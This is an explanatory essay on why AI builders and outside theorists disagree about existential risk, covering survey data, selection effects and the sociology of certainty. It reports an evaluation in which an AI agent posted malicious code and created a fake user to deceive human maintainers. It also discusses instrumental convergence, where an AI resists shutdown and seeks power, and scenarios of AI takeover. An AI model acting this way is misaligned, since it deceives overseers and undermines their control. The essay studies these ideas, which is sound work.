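# Why AI Practitioners and Outside Theorists Disagree About AI Risk

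## The groups that disagree and the explanations on offer

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Specialists' estimates of this risk differ widely. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, opens with two examples. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, estimates a 99 percent chance of such a catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to a stated catastrophe by a stated date. Field reports neither figure with a date, so the comparison is rough.

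Much of the public argument about AI risk around 2015 fit the familiar account that people who build AI are calm about it and outside theorists are worried. By 2026 that account had serious exceptions, including people at the companies that train the most capable models.

### Who the groups are

A practitioner mainly builds, trains or applies machine learning systems (software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules), in a company or a university. A theorist assesses AI risk mainly through arguments about future systems and does not build current ones. An AI safety researcher works on studying or reducing harm from AI, and may be a practitioner, a theorist or both. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

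These labels describe people's work, and in some prominent cases they are a poor guide to opinions. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, spent a career developing neural networks. *'Sock puppets'*, by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), reports his remarks at a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton said that he and his peers had always assumed that networks smarter than humans would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task) is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

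Paul Christiano, who lectured alongside Hinton, is even harder to place. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he led alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He is therefore both a practitioner and a safety researcher, and he also does a theorist's work, since much of what he argues concerns systems that do not exist yet.

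Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are exceptions in the other direction. They are a professor and a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. Much of their case is an argument about the future, so on this subject they work more like theorists than engineers, yet they are among the best-known doubters.

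### How the divide arose

Worry about AI risk predates the AI industry. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, called for research into "friendly AI", and in the following decade Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its standard academic form. None of the three built AI products for a living, though Good held a post at the Atlas Computer Laboratory when his 1965 paper came out, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

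Many engineers were unimpressed by warnings about AI risk. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls that the usual reply around 2007 was to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed this. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced concern, the reply became that no real expert agreed with them. Popular Science, for example, ran an article headlined *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. Fortune (2016) reported that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told a conference that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars".

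Even then, some practitioners agreed with the outside theorists. Alexander answered with a list of respected AI researchers who had spoken of extreme risk or of machines soon overtaking people, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He chose them for their prestige and their views, so the list shows that such practitioners existed but is little evidence of how many there were. In *The AI Wars*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, Conn (2015) reported that "few" researchers were worried at the start of 2015. Conn described this changing quickly over the year, as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* found readers and the institute held a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

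By September 2026 the roles had partly reversed. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Much of the rejection came from outside the labs. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario, but granted that Coxon could testify to what might be common thinking at the two labs where he had worked.

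This reversal may not reflect practitioners in general, because the people who spoke up chose to do so. Hubinger is also a safety researcher, a job that attracts worried people. Coxon is a better counterexample to the old picture. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

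### What is in dispute

People who argue about AI risk may disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, whether people can control it, or how to weigh a small chance of disaster. They can easily agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Ng's Mars remark was mostly about timing, since he accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) similarly distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. A reader can accept the direction and still doubt that superintelligence is a few years off.

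The separation matters for interpreting Christiano's estimates. He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He has also put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. By takeover he means that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen opposing the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Dividing the second figure by the first gives a chance of takeover, given such a system, of about 30 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the first figure assumes no slowdown and the two periods may not match. Someone who shared Christiano's view of control but thought the capability had a 1 percent chance of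 arriving within the year would put the takeover risk at about 0.3 percent.

Longer chains spread people out further. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six steps, all to be completed by 2070:

- Powerful AI systems that act on goals become possible and affordable.
- Strong incentives to build them exist.
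- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned systems seek power over humans.
- The problem grows until humanity loses power entirely.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of the six probabilities. A person who gives every step 80 percent gets an overall probability of 26 percent. Giving every step 50 percent, which is not an extreme opinion about any of them, results in 1.6 percent, about one-seventeenth as much.

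People with the same risk estimate can still weigh it differently and reach different conclusions. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. One person might want development to stop because of that figure, while another might give it little weight because they doubt that anyone can tell 1 percent from one in a million for an event without precedent.

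*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some evidence about which of these causes the most disagreement. It used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 7,477 pairs of conflicting optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Claims about cause and effect made up 40 percent of the root disagreements, forecasts 26 percent, present facts 19 percent and values 11 percent. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit this pattern. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of either profession. The share for values may also be too low, because speakers often leave their values unstated, although the method tries to reconstruct them.

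### Instrumental convergence

Much of the argument about control depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. Even if the machine doesn't value survival for its own sake, it can't calculate digits once it is switched off, and more computers would let it calculate more of them. A capable planner with this goal therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire hardware. A planner whose goal was to make paperclips would have the same reasons, so theorists think they can predict something about systems whose final goals nobody knows.

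Thorstad objects that the thesis treats several claims as one. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals. The second is that the agent will therefore pursue power, and the third, which is much stronger, is that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might hold back in the same way.

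In his Toronto lecture, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When human maintainers got in the way, it created a fake user to vouch for the code. This supports the middle claim, since the agent used deception as a means to an unrelated end, but it falls far short of supporting the strongest claim. Researchers have also begun to measure instrumental convergence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) presents the thesis as conditional and scores models' responses on six kinds of convergent behavior.

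### Five explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is a proximity effect, any influence on a person's risk estimate that comes from working close to the technology. It could run either way. Daily contact with systems that fail at easy things may calm people, and early sight of unreleased models may alarm them. (The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", in which committed users trust a technology more than its makers do, is a more complicated version.)

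Selection can make the groups disagree even if working on AI doesn't change anyone's views. If people who fear AI decline to build it, or go into safety work, the groups will differ from the start. Differences in who stays or who answers a survey can widen the gap.

A reference class is the set of past cases to which people compare a new one. Someone who compares AI to electricity will estimate a lower risk than someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species. Severin Field found a similar split between respondents who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

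Incentives may affect what people believe or only what they say. Employees with a salary and company shares have reasons to sound reassuring. But VandeHei and Allen note that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI see an incentive to sound alarming, alleging that talk of doom raises valuations and invites regulation that favors the incumbents. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also regards the extinction story as one the industry itself has imposed.

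Finally, many practitioners may not know the arguments about AI risk. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that expertise in developing AI is not expertise in AI safety, and Severin Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. The causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

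A single observation rarely distinguishes among the five explanations. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, says that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. This may be because senior people see more, which is the proximity explanation. But their outlook may also have led them to join early and stay, or they may own the most shares and so have the most to gain from promoting the company. Distinguishing the explanations requires patterns that one of them predicts and the others, taken alone, do not.

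| Explanation | Pattern that would single it out |
| --- | --- |
| Proximity effect | Among colleagues with similar prior views and pay, estimates change for those who gain hands-on access to new models and stay put for the rest. |
| Selection effect | The gap is already there among students before they choose a career, and does not grow once they start work. |
| Reference classes | People with the same job and the same knowledge of the arguments split according to the past cases they compare AI with, and move when they change the comparison. |
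| Incentives | The same person gives one estimate in public and another in anonymous answers. |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Explaining the arguments moves people who had not met them, leaves the others where they were, and narrows the gap. |

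## How closeness and self-selection could produce a gap

Suppose a survey finds that engineers at AI companies worry less about existential risk than safety researchers do. Either closeness or self-selection could produce that result, so telling them apart depends on what else each implies.

### Three versions of the proximity effect

The most familiar explanation based on closeness is that people get used to a hazard. MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that it is too simple to expect, as people commonly do, that those closest to a technology trust it most and those ignorant of it fear it.

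Part of the effect could be emotional, since few people stay frightened of something they handle every day. Part of it could also be sensible inference. An engineer who has run a system for 1,000 days without a serious accident can be about 95 percent confident that the daily chance of one is below 0.3 percent, provided the days are alike. But the AI catastrophe in dispute involves systems that could outwit their operators and are far more capable than any the engineer has run, so a safe record with chatbots is poor evidence about them.

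If familiarity is what calms practitioners, their concern should fall as they gain experience, and the people who do the most hands-on work should be the calmest. A bad accident or near miss should undo some of the effect.

Makers may also see flaws that outsiders miss. They know which tests failed, which results they could not reproduce and which design choices were guesses, so they hold their conclusions less firmly than people who see only the finished product. If so, the people closest to the technology should express the most doubt, but their risk estimates could be either higher or lower than those of outsiders.

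The third version is that makers see progress first. Someone who works with a model months before its release may be alarmed by abilities that the public doesn't know about yet. The people with the earliest access should then be the most worried, and outsiders should catch up once the model comes out. If insiders are six months ahead, their estimates should differ from outsiders' by about as much as six months of progress would change anyone's estimate, so a gap that lasts ten years needs another cause. Early access also mostly affects estimates of how capable AI is and how soon more capable systems will arrive. Someone who is confident that people can control such systems might find the same preview exciting.

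The same engineer could be used to current models, unsure why a training method works, and startled by an unreleased system. If these three effects roughly cancel out, a survey could show no relationship between closeness and concern even though closeness matters a good deal.

### Distance lends enchantment

The idea that makers are less certain than onlookers comes from the sociology of science. In 1972, the British sociologist Harry Collins began following physicists searching for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time). He later summed up a recurring finding in his field with the phrase "distance lends enchantment".

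*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) describes the "core-set" in a scientific dispute as the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the question. There may be only a dozen of them. They constantly hear each other's counter-arguments, so they are slow to reach complete certainty. In the short term, the most certain people are usually scientists just outside the core-set, who work on other subjects.

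Collins and Evans give two reasons. Scientists in that outer ring learn about the dispute from conversations, journals and the media, which all condense and simplify it. They and other consumers of science also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund cold fusion research, and small uncertainties don't help them decide. Once they have acted on a conclusion, they find it harder to sustain any remaining doubts.

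Distance can make people certain in either direction. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that science seen from further away looks "more decisively perfect—or wrong". Someone who knows the AI control problem only from summaries might feel sure that it is hopeless or sure that it is nonsense. Distance could therefore help explain both confident alarm and calm, though not LeCun's calm, since he is an insider.

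### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie modified Collins's idea. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he used 140 interviews with guidance technologists, military officers and defense officials to study how engineers and officials developed nuclear missile guidance systems. In a chapter he published later, he argues that several studies suggest a curved relationship between closeness and confidence.

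The certainty trough describes how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from the work of producing knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among the makers, who know how contingent their results are. It is lowest among committed users, who rely on the technology and believe in the program but don't produce the knowledge behind it. It rises again among outsiders who feel alienated from the institutions involved or who favor a rival technology. In missile guidance, the makers would be the guidance engineers, the committed users would be officers whose plans depended on the missiles, and the outsiders would include supporters of the bombers that missiles were displacing.

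Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied the trough to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed people in research, policy and surgery and held focus groups with members of the public. People close to the laboratory work tended to be less sure of its future than those who hoped to use the results. (The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen also tested the trough, on climate modelers.)

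Brown and Michael added that the same person can occupy two places on the curve. A researcher who is full of doubt in the laboratory may make strong claims when using the findings to raise money. A survey of AI company founders might therefore get different answers depending on whether they answered as researchers or as fundraisers.

The pattern also changed over time. As xenotransplantation ran into trouble, users learned about its problems too, and fewer people remained in the trough. People close to primary research were just as cautious about stem cells, which were then attracting similar promises, but some potential users saw stem cells as a new hope, separate from the disappointment of xenotransplantation. Brown and Michael describe their fieldwork as a small snapshot, so it is better as an illustration of the pattern than as evidence of how common it is.

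### Where AI engineers fall

Many practitioners do not make the models they work with. A typical one is an engineer at a bank who builds a customer service tool on top of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. This engineer applies machine learning for a living and would count as a practitioner in almost any survey, but resembles MacKenzie's committed user. The engineer learns about the model's training from documentation and published test scores, which are digested sources in Collins's sense, and must decide whether to launch the product. If the trough applies to AI, such engineers should be more certain than the people who trained the model.

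The comparison is imperfect because an officer in the missile force could not try out a nuclear war, while the engineer at the bank can try the model thousands of times and watch it make mistakes. Such engineers may know more than the model's makers about how it behaves with real customers, but much less about how it came to behave that way.

A person's place on the curve also depends on which piece of knowledge is at issue. The people who train models are the makers of knowledge about whether next year's models will be more capable. But the makers of knowledge about whether a safety technique will keep those models under control are the safety researchers who develop and test it. An engineer at the same company who works on faster training is then a user of their results. If the trough applies here, the safety researchers should doubt their own methods while the rest of the company trusts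 them.

University researchers are just as hard to place as a group. A professor who trains small vision models is in the same broad field as the people who train the largest language models, but is outside the core-set on questions about those models. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no special authority on technical matters outside their specialties. A survey that treats all "AI experts" as one group will mix makers with users and onlookers, so it could hide a real trough.

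Theorists belong on the far side of the curve, though "alienated" describes only some of them. Yudkowsky, for example, initially wanted to create a friendly AI, so he wasn't rejecting the technology itself.

### Certainty is separate from risk

The trough describes how sure people are, not how much danger they see. A maker might think the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, depending on whether a certain safety method works, while a user is sure it is 10 percent. Both would answer "10 percent" in a survey. But strong evidence that the method works would lower the maker's estimate to about 1 percent, and might not change the user's at all.

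Doubt can also push a risk estimate in either direction. An engineer who doubts that models will keep improving will tend to give a lower estimate, while one who doubts that safety training will still work on stronger models will tend to give a higher one. The trough therefore can't explain why practitioners would be calm and theorists worried without a premise about what each group is sure of. For example, if committed users are sure the technology is under control, they would give estimates near zero, and both makers and outsiders would give higher ones.

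The word "uncertainty" is also ambiguous, because MacKenzie's curve places outsiders high for not accepting what the program's supporters believe about it, whether they are undecided or convinced that the supporters are wrong, often on moral, economic or political grounds. Yampolskiy, with his estimate of 99 percent, has very little confidence that AI companies can control what they build, but he is hardly unsure about the outcome. To test whether the trough exists for AI risk, researchers would have to ask people for a range as well as a single estimate, and ask what evidence would change their answers.

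### Four points of selection

Selection can act at four points in a career, and at most of them it could work in either direction.

Students who think that advanced AI would be a disaster may decide to study something else, which would leave people in the AI field less worried than the pool of students they came from. But some people learn machine learning because the danger worries them. The balance may have changed, since a student choosing a subject in 2005 was much less likely to have heard the arguments about AI risk than one choosing today.

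Self-selection is most obvious in who moves into safety work. People seldom devote their careers to a danger they consider imaginary, though a few may join for the pay or the technical problems.

Two filters affect who joins a frontier lab, and they partly oppose each other. People who regard AI as ordinary software have less reason to choose a company that wants to build machines more capable than humans, so lab employees probably expect faster progress than other practitioners do. People who expect such machines to be catastrophic have a strong reason to refuse the job. Many of those who remain will think the technology is powerful and that they, or their employer, can handle it. Some will think the work will go ahead anyway and that careful people should do it. Lab employees have remarked on this kind of selection.

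Resignation is the last filter, and its effect can easily be mistaken for the effect of experience. Suppose a lab hires 1,000 people at once, of whom 200 put the risk at 30 percent and 800 put it at 2 percent. Each year, a fifth of the worried employees and a twentieth of the others resign. After five years, about 66 of the worried employees and 619 of the others remain, and the average estimate has dropped from 7.6 percent to 4.7 percent. An observer who compared new staff with veterans might conclude that working at the lab reassures people, even though nobody changed their mind. If the two resignation rates were swapped, the veterans would average about 12 percent, which would fit Samuel Marks's remark about worried senior staff.

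People may also choose their fields based on how they like to reason, rather than on their opinions about AI. Those who like abstract arguments may become philosophers, and those who trust only what they can test may become engineers. At 20, both groups might have no view on AI risk. When they later read Bostrom, the philosophers might find him more convincing. A survey of them as students would find no gap in opinion, even though the difference that later caused one already existed.

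### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how large a gap selection can create. Of 10,000 machine learning researchers, 2,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent and the other 8,000 put it at 2 percent, so the average is 7.6 percent. Real opinions vary much more.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the worried researchers move into safety work, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. That makes 200 people from the first group and 40 from the second. These 240 new safety researchers have an average estimate of about 25 percent, while the remaining 9,760 researchers have an average of about 7 percent. The safety researchers' average is about three and a half times as high, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

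Medians, the middle values that surveys often report, exaggerate the contrast. The median safety researcher in this example gives 30 percent, and the median researcher who stayed gives 2 percent. Readers who see only those two figures could conclude that the groups have nothing in common, even though 1,800 of the researchers who stayed are as worried as the typical safety researcher. Nine out of ten worried researchers work outside safety.

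The average in the safety group depends on how much likelier the worried researchers are to move than the others. In the example they are 20 times as likely. If both rates were ten times lower, only 24 people would move, but their average would still be about 25 percent. If the worried were only five times as likely to move, the average would be about 18 percent, and if they were twice as likely, about 11 percent. Selection can therefore produce a large gap only if people sort themselves quite strongly by opinion. Selection alone could not raise the average to 40 percent, because nobody in the original population gave a figure that high.

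In the model, so few people leave for safety work that the average estimate among the researchers who stay drops only from 7.6 to about 7.2 percent. Selection can therefore explain why safety researchers are worried, but not why the others are calm, since they were already calm before anyone left.

Selection at entry could help explain that calm. Suppose the 10,000 researchers came from a pool of 12,000 interested students. Of these, 4,000 put the risk at 30 percent and the rest averaged 2 percent, but half of the worried students chose other careers. The average estimate would be about 11 percent among all the students and 7.6 percent among those who entered the field. Surveys of machine learning researchers would not include the 2,000 who went elsewhere, some of whom might later become outside critics.

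### Selection and who is right

None of this shows which group has the better estimate. The 2,000 worried researchers might have read the arguments carefully and understood something the others missed, or a frightening book might have misled them. Either way, the same people would move into safety work, and a survey would find the same gap.

Self-selection is a weak reason to dismiss what safety researchers or engineers believe about AI risk. People sometimes object that safety researchers would not have taken the job unless they already believed in the danger, but the same objection applies to engineers who stayed in their jobs because they saw no danger. A doctor who takes up tuberculosis research because she thinks the disease is neglected may well be right, and her choice of career is no evidence that she is wrong.

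Selection does weaken arguments based on how many researchers hold a view. In the example, the five out of six safety researchers who put the risk at 30 percent all held that view before they took the job. Their agreement adds nothing to the known fact that a fifth of the original researchers were worried. For the same reason, the large calm majority among those who stayed is no additional evidence of safety.

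Combining the groups in proportion to their size is a partial remedy, and it brings the average back to 7.6 percent. This reverses the sorting between safety work and other research, but it still leaves out the students who never entered the field and the people who ignored the survey. Even a perfect average of what everyone believed beforehand could be badly wrong about AI. Judging whether it is wrong requires examining the reasons people had for their estimates.

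### Telling selection from learning

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after a career move. The table gives three invented histories, using rounded averages close to those in the worked example.

| What happened | Movers before | Movers after | Stayers before | Stayers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection only | 25% | 25% | 7% | 7% |
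| Change on the job only | 7% | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| Some of each | 16% | 25% | 7% | 7% |

The "after" columns are identical in all three rows. A survey taken at one time records only those columns, no matter how many people answer it.

In Field's survey, safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came from one program, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. People who apply for a safety fellowship probably cared about the subject beforehand, so their answers can't show how safety work affects opinions. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning. Distance from the technology may have made them more worried, or they may have already been worried and spent their time studying safety theory instead.

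A study that followed people over time would need to measure their opinions more than once before they changed jobs. Someone might read an alarming paper in March, become worried and take a safety job in September. If the only earlier measurement was from the previous year, the worry would look like an effect of the job rather than the reason for taking it. The study would also need people who stayed in their jobs, because a striking new model could alarm everyone at once. Subtracting the change in opinion among those who stayed from the change among those who moved would remove that shared effect, as long as both groups reacted to the model in the same way.

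Even a clear change in views after the move wouldn't prove that people had learned something true, because new employees pick up their colleagues' opinions along with their knowledge. Asking them what changed their minds might help, especially if they could name a result or experiment that outsiders could check.

The study would also have to be large or carefully targeted. In the worked example, only 2.4 percent of researchers move into safety work, so following 1,000 randomly chosen researchers would yield about 24 movers. Recruiting people when they apply for jobs at labs or safety organizations, before they know the result, would be more efficient. Researchers could then compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Both groups wanted the job, so a difference that appeared only after the hiring decision would be much harder to attribute to selection.

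## The repeated survey of machine learning authors

Much of the evidence about practitioners' risk estimates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, lead researcher at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so it can't separate selection from learning. But it does show what numerical estimates a large group of practitioners give when asked.

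### Who took part

Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. The first two waves covered the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2022, 738 people replied, about 17 percent of those invited. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace describes the 2016 response rate only as somewhat higher.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, which added three more conferences and a journal. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022, and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. That is respectable for a mailing of this size. A larger University College London survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only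 4 percent.

### The risk questions

Respondents in 2023 gave their views on catastrophe twice. First, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can without help do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

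Near the end, each respondent received one of three further questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on", then named a cause and the same result, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the words that differed.

| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answers in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
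| "future AI advances causing" the result | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the result | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| "future AI advances causing" the result "within the next 100 years" | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

The 2016 wave had only the five-outcome question, and its median was also 5 percent.

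### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In 2023, the mean answer to the most plainly worded question was more than three times the median. This happens when most people give low numbers and a minority give very high ones. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.3 percent, with the two highest answers accounting for almost three-quarters of the mean. If the last person had answered 100 instead of 80, the mean would rise to 18.3 percent and the median would not change.

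The real answers were about as lopsided as these. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19 percent or more.

The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean pools everyone's views into a single estimate and gives full weight to the very worried, but it depends heavily on whether those people chose their numbers carefully. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagreed.

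### How wording changes the answers

Some of the differences in the table are hard to justify logically. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control should have produced the lower number. It produced the higher one in both years, and the 2023 samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The mistake resembles what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that includes it.

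The 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Respondents may have thought that any catastrophe would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Respondents to the five-outcome question had to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. That assumption should raise the probability of catastrophe, or at least not lower it, yet the mean was 9 percent, against 16.2 percent for the plain question. The format is a likely cause, since people who divide 100 percent among five outcomes must leave room for the other four, and a single blank gives them no such reminder.

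Questions about timing gave even less consistent results. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation that well. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. Part of the gap may arise because respondents considered surgeons, truck drivers and other particular jobs before the question about all occupations.

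Even for the same milestone, forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Some people named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years.

Differences of a few points between this survey and another may therefore reflect only a change of wording. A much larger effect is possible in principle. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents wrote 5 percent when they meant something minuscule, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1. That is a fair reply about the median, though some people may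 still use 5 percent to mean "small but worth mentioning".

### How dated the figures are

The 2023 answers are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October 2025 she again described them as "coming soon". As of early December 2026, neither those results nor any from a later wave appear to be public.

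The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the institute's expert panel expected AI to have more impact than the panel had expected nine months earlier. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 wave, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent chose faster progress. The questions differed and the samples may have too, so the comparison is only a hint that researchers have changed their minds.

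Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but answers to the survey's plain question about extinction risk hardly changed.

### The people who did not answer

About 85 percent of the people who received the invitation never replied. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a catastrophe a probability of at least 10 percent. Applied to all 2,778 respondents, the lower share is about 1,050 people. If none of the 15,681 people who didn't reply held the same view, the share among all 18,459 people invited would be about 6 percent, and if all of them did, it would be about 91 percent.

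| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of everyone invited, using 37.8% | Share of everyone invited, using 51.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None would give 10% or more | 6% | 8% |
| They are half as likely as respondents to do so | 22% | 30% |
| They are as likely as respondents to do so | 38% | 51% |
| All would give 10% or more | 91% | 93% |

Grace and colleagues looked up public career details for 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see how much the two groups differed. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66 percent for women, 69 percent for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84 percent for people in Asia.

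The shortage of people from industry matters most for the dispute between practitioners and theorists, but it probably didn't distort the median much, because respondents in industry and academia both had a median of 5 percent. More answers from Asia might have raised the overall median, since respondents who earned their first degree there had a median of 10 percent. Seniority made only a modest difference. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' results page for that wave, reports that 57.8 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 48 percent of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

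People with similar careers can still hold different opinions, so how respondents came to take part also matters. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Grace also analyzed separately the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious cause to promote, and their median estimate was also 5 percent.

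This is good evidence that a group of worried activists did not produce the result, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. The median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent if fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. That is a difference of only nine points from the respondents. The exact median is therefore sensitive to who responded, but concern would be rare in the field only if respondents and non-respondents were very different.

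### The dispute over funding and framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon after the 2023 results came out. One objection concerns the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 survey.

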